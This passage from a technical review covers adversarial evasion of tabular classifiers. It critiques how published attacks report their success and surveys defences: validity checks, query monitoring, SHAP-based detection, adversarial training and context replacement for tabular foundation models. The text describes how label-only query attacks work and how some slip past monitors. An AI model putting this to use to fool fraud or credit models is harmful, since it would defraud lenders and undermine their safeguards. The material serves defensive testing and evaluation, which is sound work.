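Even if the code kept fractions between steps, that wouldn't fully explain the result. The update rule in the paper's appendix moves a feature by α each time, so ten steps of 0.1 add up to one unit. Under the true rule for the scale, a one-unit edit to a single feature can change the class of only 261 of the 625 possible rows, or 42%. For example, a scale with a weight of 5 at distance 5 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 1 on the right has products of 25 and 1, so a one-unit edit can't change which side is heavier. The trained models don't follow the true rule exactly, so their share will differ from 42%, but 100% seems very unlikely.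 Ten steps could add up to four of the original units if Kazoom and colleagues had first rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, but they don't mention doing so.

A smaller question is how the accuracies were calculated. The random forest's confusion matrix covers 125 test rows, 100 of them classified correctly, which matches its accuracy of 80.00%. With 125 rows, every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.8 percentage points, but none of the other seven is. They may be averages over several splits of the data, though the paper doesn't state this.

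The checks on iterations and rounding both suggest that the code behind the results differs from the printed method. The reported success rates may still be correct, but a reader can't tell which attack achieved them. The code would show which one was used, but it doesn't appear to be public, and Kazoom and colleagues don't seem to have published a revised version since they withdrew the preprint.

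A 100% success rate on a small test set is also imprecise. If the test set had 125 rows and the attack succeeded on all of them, the true success rate could still be as low as 97.6% at the 95% confidence level. The difference between 100% on Balance Scale and 97% elsewhere may therefore be partly due to chance.

### Random noise of the same size

If a model changes its answer after almost any edit, even a poor attack will succeed often. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) controls for this by submitting randomly changed rows alongside the attacked ones. Its measure is

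gap = evasion rate − random-noise rate

The experiment covered three models on two network-traffic datasets. For each feature, the noise was a random number between −ε and ε, where ε is the largest change that the attack could make to any feature, measured in standard deviations. For TabICL, a neural network that classifies new rows from labelled examples supplied with them, the gap changed as follows:

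| Dataset | Gap at ε = 0.05 | Gap at ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.351 | 0.006 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.001 | 0.514 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack was much better than noise at the smallest size and hardly better at the largest. On N-BaIoT, the opposite happened. A test at one size on one dataset could therefore have made the same attack look either much better than noise or hardly better. A gap near zero between the two success rates can mean that both methods succeed often or that neither does, so a tester should report both rates as well as the gap.

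The same experiment avoided several problems that raise doubts about Kazoom and colleagues' results. It attacked only rows that the model had classified correctly, so the model's existing errors could not count as successes. It submitted unchanged rows twice and got the same answer each time, which rules out random changes in the model's output. It also repeated every setting five times with different samples of the data.

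The noise was still somewhat weaker than the attack, although both had the same budget. A uniform random number between −ε and ε has an average size of ε/2, while an optimised attack can push every feature to the limit. Part of the attack's advantage over noise may therefore come from larger changes rather than better directions. Choosing +ε or −ε at random for each feature would be a stricter control.

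For a label-only attack, the noise should move each record as far as the attack did. On the three-feature loan model, refinement with α = 1 ended 15 units from the original record. If years can't be negative, 721 whole-number records lie at exactly that distance, and the model approves 51 of them, or 7%. An attack that succeeds on nearly every record at such distances would be far better than chance. If the model approved 90% of the noisy records, the same success rate would mostly show that the model's answers change easily. On a larger table, the tester would sample valid records at the right distance instead of counting them all, and report those queries separately from the attack's.

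### The exact minimum for a tree ensemble

An attack that beats noise may still make a larger change than it needs to. For tree ensembles, an owner can measure how much larger. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) turns the search for the closest evading record into a mixed-integer program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, together with a quantity for a solver to minimise.

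The method has five parts:

1. Each comparison in the trees, such as "income < €3,000", gets a variable p that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Comparisons on the same feature have to agree. If income is below €3,000, it is also below €3,500, so p₁ ≤ p₂.
3. Each leaf gets a variable l. In every tree, exactly one leaf variable is 1, and it has to match the comparisons on the path to that leaf.
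4. The model's score is the sum of the active leaves' values v. For a record with a negative score, the changed record must satisfy Σ v l ≥ 0.
5. The solver minimises the distance from the original record.

The fifth part works because the trees treat all values between two neighbouring thresholds the same. A feature that stays in its original interval can keep its value, which adds nothing to the distance. If it moves to another interval, the smallest change takes it to the nearest edge. The distance therefore depends only on the comparisons. Kantchelian and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of the p variables plus a constant when it measures the number of changed features, the sum of the changes or the straight-line distance. For the largest single change, they add one extra variable.

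The program can also include validity rules. If the lender's four employment columns each have the comparison "column < 0.5", exactly three of the four must be true, which leaves one active category. The tester can hold a column like age constant by keeping all its comparisons at their original answers. A rule such as total debt = mortgage debt + card debt needs extra variables for the amounts, because the comparisons record only which interval each amount falls in.

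The tester can compute two numbers from the exact result. The first is the ratio of the distance the attack found to the true minimum. In the loan example, which is small enough to solve by hand, the attack found a change of 15 units when 12 were enough, a ratio of 1.25. The second is the share of records whose exact minimum is at most ε. No attack can succeed on a larger share of records within ε, so a higher reported rate means that the attack and the solver used different rules or that one of them contains an error.

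High accuracy does not mean a model is hard to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. The two tree ensembles had test errors of only 0.20% and 0.25%, but they could be evaded with the smallest changes under every distance measure.

The solver needs the whole model and can be very slow. For one ensemble trained to resist attacks, Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best record the solver had found after an hour, because the search was still unfinished after a day on a six-core machine. The distance to a record from an unfinished search is only an upper bound on the minimum distance. A model owner can limit the work by running the solver on a random sample of, say, 50 records, but should report how many searches finished.

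### Success and visibility together

An attack can buy a higher success rate with larger or stranger changes. *TabAttackBench* measured both sides for five gradient-based attacks on four models and eleven datasets, with random noise as a baseline. It used four measures of how noticeable the changed records are:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Straight-line distance from the original record |
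| Sparsity | Share of features changed |
| Deviation | Share of changed records that a statistical test marks as outliers |
| Sensitivity | Size of the changes relative to each feature's normal spread |

On all four measures, a lower value means a less noticeable change. On the Adult income dataset, FGSM, BIM and PGD, which limit the largest change to any feature, usually succeeded more often than DeepFool and C&W, which look for a small total change. But nearly 100% of the records from the first three attacks were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for C&W. Ranking the attacks by success alone would have favoured the ones whose records a simple filter could catch.

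Visibility alone can be just as misleading. On phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, C&W changed no features when it attacked logistic regression, so its records were perfectly inconspicuous. The benchmark's success formula counts every row whose final label is wrong, including rows the model had already misclassified. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 71% on this dataset, so an attack that changes nothing would get a success rate of about 29%. This also affects the noise baseline, whose highest success rate was 65.9%.

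*TabAttackBench* also combines the four measures into one imperceptibility score, using the harmonic mean. This is meant to expose a weakness in any one measure. But the harmonic mean depends most on the smallest values, which here are the good ones, so one good measure can hide three bad ones. For example, if the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 0.03, every record is an outlier and 90% of the features have changed, yet the score is 0.11. Four values of 0.15 would score 0.15, which counts as more noticeable. Reporting the measures separately is safer.

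None of the four measures covers validity. The *Expert Systems with Applications* version of *TabAttackBench* opens with a changed loan application from German Credit, which it presents as a minor and realistic edit. The loan's duration rises from 24 to 31.3 months, the amount nearly doubles, and the applicant's age falls from 64 to 58.6. An applicant can't get younger, so this record would fail the mutability rule however small the changes looked on average.

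An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. If an attack may change a record by up to ε, raising ε should never make it less successful, because the smaller changes are still allowed. But in *TabAttackBench*, BIM's success rate against one neural network on a breast cancer dataset fell from about 35% to nearly zero as ε grew. Taking more, smaller steps removed the drop. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, PGD did worse in one case than FGSM, a simpler one-step attack, and the paper similarly attributes this to PGD's settings. A new attack can easily look better than an old one run with unsuitable step sizes.

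### A reporting checklist

A published test should state:

1. How many rows it attacked, the model's accuracy on them, and whether the attack skipped rows that the model already got wrong.
2. What the model returned at each stage, including the stage that computed the attribution weights.
3. The success rate at several distance limits, with the typical distance and the number of changed features.
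4. The share of attacked rows that ended as valid records with the wanted label, after any repair and a final query.
5. The typical and highest number of queries per record, with attribution queries included, and how many runs reached a limit.
6. The success rate of random valid changes of the same size, and the result of refinement with a random feature order.
7. For tree ensembles, the ratio to the exact minimum on a sample of records, if the tester has the model file.
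8. The results of older attacks on the same trained models, with the same rules and budget and with tuned settings.
9. For a sample of successful records, whether someone who knows the subject thinks the new label is wrong.
10. The spread over repeated runs, and the code that produced the results.

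## Detecting probing and hardening the model

A model owner who finds that small edits flip the model's predictions can refuse a record before it reaches the model, monitor the sequence of records each account submits, or check whether the model reached its prediction in an unusual way. The owner can also train the model to give the same prediction after small edits, or limit what the service returns.

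### Rejecting invalid records

The rules that define a tester's valid set can also protect the service. If the lender's website rejects applications with 3.4 credit accounts, or with a total debt that doesn't equal the sum of its parts, an attack can use only records that satisfy the rules.

This stops attacks that ignore the rules, such as unconstrained HopSkipJump, but does much less against an attacker who knows them. Cartella and colleagues built type and mutability rules into their attacks, which still succeeded on every application.

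A service can avoid some checks by computing derived columns itself. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, describe a card-fraud model that uses features such as the number of payments made with a card in the last 24 hours. A fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't enter that count directly. Similarly, the lender could ask for mortgage debt and card debt and add them up. Columns like age are harder to protect, because a single form doesn't show that an applicant who enters 29 today entered 34 yesterday. The lender has to keep earlier applications for comparison or check a document.

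Exact rules affect few ordinary applicants, since they reject only typing errors and impossible values. Mined rules are riskier because they can turn away genuine customers. Ben-Tov and colleagues' rules rejected 12% of genuine records in the Bank Marketing dataset. A tester might accept that rate, but a bank probably would not.

### Watching for runs of similar records

A rate limit is the simplest control on repeated queries. It slows attacks that need thousands of queries but hardly affects one like the nine-query run on the small loan model. Oksuz and colleagues similarly note that query limits make it harder to copy a model, but that a copying attack that needs few queries can look like ordinary use. A rate limit also affects applicants who want to compare several loan amounts.

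Query monitoring compares queries to find what they have in common. In the loan run, the queries formed a sequence that few customers would produce by accident. The distance from each bisection query to the previous record halved each time, from 64 units to 32, 16, 8 and 4. The small-step refinement then submitted six records, each one or two units from the last.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several monitors of this kind. One uses an encoder to turn each query into a short list of numbers, then compares that list with those from the same account's earlier queries. Another, boundary detection, flags accounts that send many queries for which the model's two highest class probabilities are almost equal. The owner can compute these probabilities even if the service returns only labels. On the loan model, all six small-step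 refinement queries scored within 3 points of the 60-point cut-off, whereas the first bisection query scored 29 points above it.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries into graphs, so a long attack forms a connected group even when unrelated requests arrive in between. A quick statistical test flags suspicious graphs, and a trained classifier then runs only on those. To save memory, the system moves harmless queries to disk and periodically resets its stored graphs.

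A similarity check may flag legitimate use as an attack, because ordinary users also send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. Similarly, a loan applicant might try €12,000, then €11,000, then €10,000. Boundary detection has a different weakness. An honest applicant who is close to the cut-off and keeps correcting the form will produce many borderline queries.

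Even with a low false-alarm rate, most flagged users can be innocent. Suppose 20,000 people use the lender's website in a month and ten of them are running attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 200 ordinary users. The lender could reasonably ask those 209 people for an extra document, but not close their accounts.

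There don't seem to be any published detection and false-alarm rates for query monitoring on tabular data, and rates for images would be a poor guide to loan forms. A lender can measure its own rates by replaying a month of real requests mixed with authorised test runs. Those runs should include several attacks and a tester who knows how the monitor works. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* reports that some label-only attacks get past Blacklight, another similarity-based monitor, so a monitor that catches one attack may miss others.

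### Attributions that don't fit the predicted class

A single record can also look suspicious. An applicant whose record has just crossed the decision boundary may be approved for different reasons from most approved applicants. The owner can check for this by comparing the record's attribution weights with those of ordinary records in the predicted class.

Itzhakev and colleagues tested this idea on their three tables of Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video broadcasts. For each class and feature, they recorded the lowest and highest SHAP values among unaltered training records. Their check flags a record if any of its SHAP values falls outside the range for its predicted class. They applied it to records that had already fooled one of four tree ensembles:

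| Table and attack | Gradient boosting | LightGBM | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, Boundary Attack | 100% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| Hate, HopSkipJump | 96.7% | 78.0% | 67.6% | 30.8% |
| ICU, Boundary Attack | 29.0% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| ICU, HopSkipJump | 19.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| VideoTQ, Boundary Attack | 5.3% | 7.3% | 38.9% | 66.6% |
| VideoTQ, HopSkipJump | 9.4% | 1.5% | 25.2% | 87.6% |

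The check rarely flagged either attack on three of the four ICU models or on two of the four VideoTQ models. The high rates on Hate may owe something to the small size of the dataset. A range based on few records is narrow, so it excludes more of everything, including ordinary records. If a class has n training records, a new ordinary record falls outside the range for one feature with a probability of about 2/(n + 1). For d features, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

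2d / (n + 1)

Hate has 115 features and about 400 hateful users in its training data, which limits the false-alarm rate to at most about 56%. The real rate is probably much lower, because a record that is unusual in one feature is often unusual in others too. For the tens of thousands of surviving ICU patients, the limit is below 1%. Itzhakev and colleagues don't report a measured false-alarm rate with their SHAP results, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the tables reflects better detection.

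The paper also compares class-specific ranges with a single range for all classes. On VideoTQ's random forest, the single range caught none of the records from either attack, while the class-specific ranges caught 66.6% and 87.6%. A plausible explanation is that a contribution that is normal for a low-resolution broadcast may be very odd for a high-resolution one. However, each class's range lies inside the range for all classes, so the class-specific check should never flag fewer records. In several of the paper's results it flags fewer, including 38.9% against the single range's 47.0% for the Boundary Attack on VideoTQ's XGBoost model, so the two checks must also have differed in some other way.

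Itzhakev and colleagues also ran two types of detector on the feature values themselves, again with a separate detector for each class. One was an isolation forest, and the other was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary records. A record it rebuilds badly is probably unusual, so they flagged records whose rebuilding error exceeded the average by more than two standard deviations. The autoencoder's false-alarm rates ranged from 0.07% to 4.99%, depending on the table and class, and they set the isolation forest to match those rates.

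On ICU, the isolation forest caught 95% to 97% of the records from the Boundary Attack, most of which the SHAP check had missed, but only about 20% to 30% of those from HopSkipJump. On VideoTQ, neither detector caught more than about a quarter of the records from either attack. The SHAP check did better in other cases. For example, it flagged 90.3% of the records from one surrogate-based attack on VideoTQ, while the two value-based detectors caught almost none. Running both kinds of check is therefore sensible, although it produces more false alarms.

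Most false alarms affect people with unusual but genuine records. A self-employed applicant with a high income and large debts may be a good customer and still look unlike most approved applicants. Itzhakev and colleagues did not test the detectors against an attacker who knew about them, or against the two-stage attack, which restores as many features as it can and so may leave fewer unusual values to detect.

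### SHAP fingerprints on network traffic

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, report much higher detection rates. They used traffic from 105 internet-connected devices and a neural network that labels each flow benign or malicious. An autoencoder learned to rebuild lists of SHAP values from unaltered traffic, and the detector flags any flow whose list it rebuilds badly. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the error on unaltered validation data. With 10,000 altered records for each attack and 10,000 unaltered ones, the results were:

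| Attack | Detected by SHAP autoencoder | Detected by comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.48% | 89.77% |
| PGD | 100% | 92.10% |
| DeepFool | 99.04% | 66.49% |
| False alarms on unaltered traffic | 0.45% | 2.65% |

The comparison model was an autoencoder with adversarial training. All three attacks need gradients from the classifier, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a label-only attack. The attacker had full access to the classifier but targeted only that model and didn't try to keep the SHAP values normal, so the detector wasn't tested against an attacker who knew about it.

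The 0.45% false-alarm rate may not apply to ordinary traffic. According to the paper's equations, the autoencoder learned only from malicious flows. If the 10,000 unaltered test records were also malicious, the rate does not measure how often the detector would flag harmless traffic, which is what matters to the owner of a camera or thermostat. The paper's table of average SHAP values also probably contains an error. It lists identical values for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features, although the two attacks change records differently and the detector missed a different number of altered records for each.

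### Training on attacked records

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In each round, the owner attacks the current model, adds the changed records to the training data with their original labels, and updates the model. The aim is to find parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the worst allowed version of each record:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over allowed x′ of loss(model(x′), y) ]

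The method assumes that y is still the correct label for x′, which can easily be false for tabular data. In the Balance Scale data, changing one feature by one unit can change the true class of 42% of rows, so training on those edited rows with their old labels would train the model to misclassify them. Similarly, if a lender trains its model to keep rejecting an applicant whose income rises by €400, the model will also reject people who really got that raise and can now afford the loan.

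In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues developed adversarial boosting, an early form of adversarial training for tree ensembles. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images of the digits 2 and 6, choosing changes that pushed the model's output as far as possible toward the wrong digit. They judged 28 pixels too few to turn a 2 into a 6, so the labels stayed correct. The search was quick because it found the effect of every one-feature change by visiting each node of a tree at most once. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million changed images.

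Hardening did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, a difference of one image out of 1,990. The hardened model needed deeper trees, but it was harder to evade by changing a few pixels than any of the seven other models. Kantchelian and colleagues measured this with attacks that had full access to the hardened model, which is a much stronger test than trying old attacks on it.

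But the hardened model was easier to evade than the original under the other three distances, which measure the size of the changes. A loan model trained only against edits to two or three columns could similarly become more sensitive to small edits spread over many columns. The owner should therefore test a hardened model with several distances, including ones not used in training.

Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, adapted adversarial training to tables with engineered features. Their attack changes only what a fraudster controls, then recalculates the features the model sees. If a card's total for the last hour is 1,200 and the attack lowers the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Moving a payment to a different time is harder because it changes which other payments fall inside each time window. Recomputing the windows in every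 round would be slow, so they trained separate models to estimate the new values.

They also set a price for each edit with the help of fraud experts:

| Edit | Price |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number only | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

The data held about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The training attacks used the model's scores. Melo and colleagues then tested each finished model with new attacks adapted to it. Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive ones, the original model did no better than guessing, while the hardened models kept much of their performance. The model trained on attacks with a limit of 30, too low for the attacker to change cards, resisted small attacks better than models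 trained on attacks with higher limits.

Without any attack, the hardened models performed 4% to 7% worse on later test data, measured by how much fraud they caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of legitimate payments. A bank that adopts such a model must therefore let more ordinary fraud through or block more honest customers. In one of the settings tested on validation data, performance fell by only about 1%, so validation results may understate the loss.

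### Replacing rows in a model's context

The owner of a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, can instead harden it without changing its weights, by changing the context, meaning the labelled rows supplied with each new row. Djilani and colleagues divide the context into five parts, attack the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context, and put the changed rows back with their original labels. They repeat this for each part over up to 20 rounds. Every attack starts from the unaltered row, so the changes don't build up across rounds.

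They compared this with adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights. The attack combined gradient steps with a genetic search and satisfied each table's constraints. "Accuracy under attack" below is the share of positive-class rows that the model still classified correctly, while clean accuracy covers all unaltered test rows.

| Model and data | Accuracy under attack, original | After fine-tuning | After context replacement | Clean accuracy, original → context replacement |
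|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, credit | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% | 68.1% → 67.5% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% | 96.4% → 95.3% |
| TabPFNv2, hospital | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% | 85.8% → 85.4% |
| TabICL, credit | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% | 68.1% → 68.0% |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% | 96.4% → 95.7% |
| TabICL, hospital | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% | 83.6% → 81.5% |

Context replacement did much better than fine-tuning in every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points. The test was demanding because the attacker had access to the weights and the context, and could make larger changes than those used in the defence. However, the test included no label-only attack.

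The choice of training attack strongly affected how well hardening worked. When Djilani and colleagues hardened TabPFNv2 on the phishing data using gradient steps alone, it classified 94.7% of rows correctly under the same kind of attack but only 25.9% under the combined attack, almost the same as with no defence. An owner who tested only with the training attack would have missed this weakness.

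Some conventional neural networks remained more robust than either foundation model after ordinary adversarial training. TabTransformer, for example, still classified 69.9% of positive-class rows in the credit data correctly. But the same training badly damaged STG, another neural network for tables. Its share of correctly classified positive-class rows in the credit data fell from 66.0% to 16.7% without an attack, and from 52.6% to 13.4% under attack. Context replacement caused no such failure, which is an advantage for an owner who lacks the resources to retrain and check many models.

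### Withholding explanations

If a lender gives applicants SHAP values with each decision, it also gives a tester a feature order without extra queries. Withholding the values removes that source, but a tester can still estimate weights from labels or a surrogate. Oksuz and colleagues also distinguish between explanations that a service releases and those an attacker derives from its predictions. They cite model-copying attacks on services that returned no explanations, where derived explanations still gave attackers part of the advantage. Magara and colleagues likewise found that bin edges computed from an attacker's own data usually worked as well as the service's.

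If the defender withholds feature attributions, an attacker needs more queries to estimate the weights, and KernelSHAP's default settings use enough to trigger most rate limits. But the attacker can run the refinement step without weights, which takes far fewer queries.

A lender could instead release less precise explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that a set of defences using clipping, masking and noise reduced leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In a model-copying study, however, altering the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by no more than 0.65 points. Neither result concerns evasion. Replacing the numbers with a ranked list of reasons would keep much of the benefit for applicants, but it would also keep the ranking that refinement uses.

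Withholding explanations harms applicants. Someone refused credit because of card debt may spend months trying to raise their income instead of reducing the debt, and applicants will find it harder to notice when the lender has used a wrong figure. These harms are easy to foresee, whereas no published test has yet shown that a SHAP ranking makes refining an attack more efficient.
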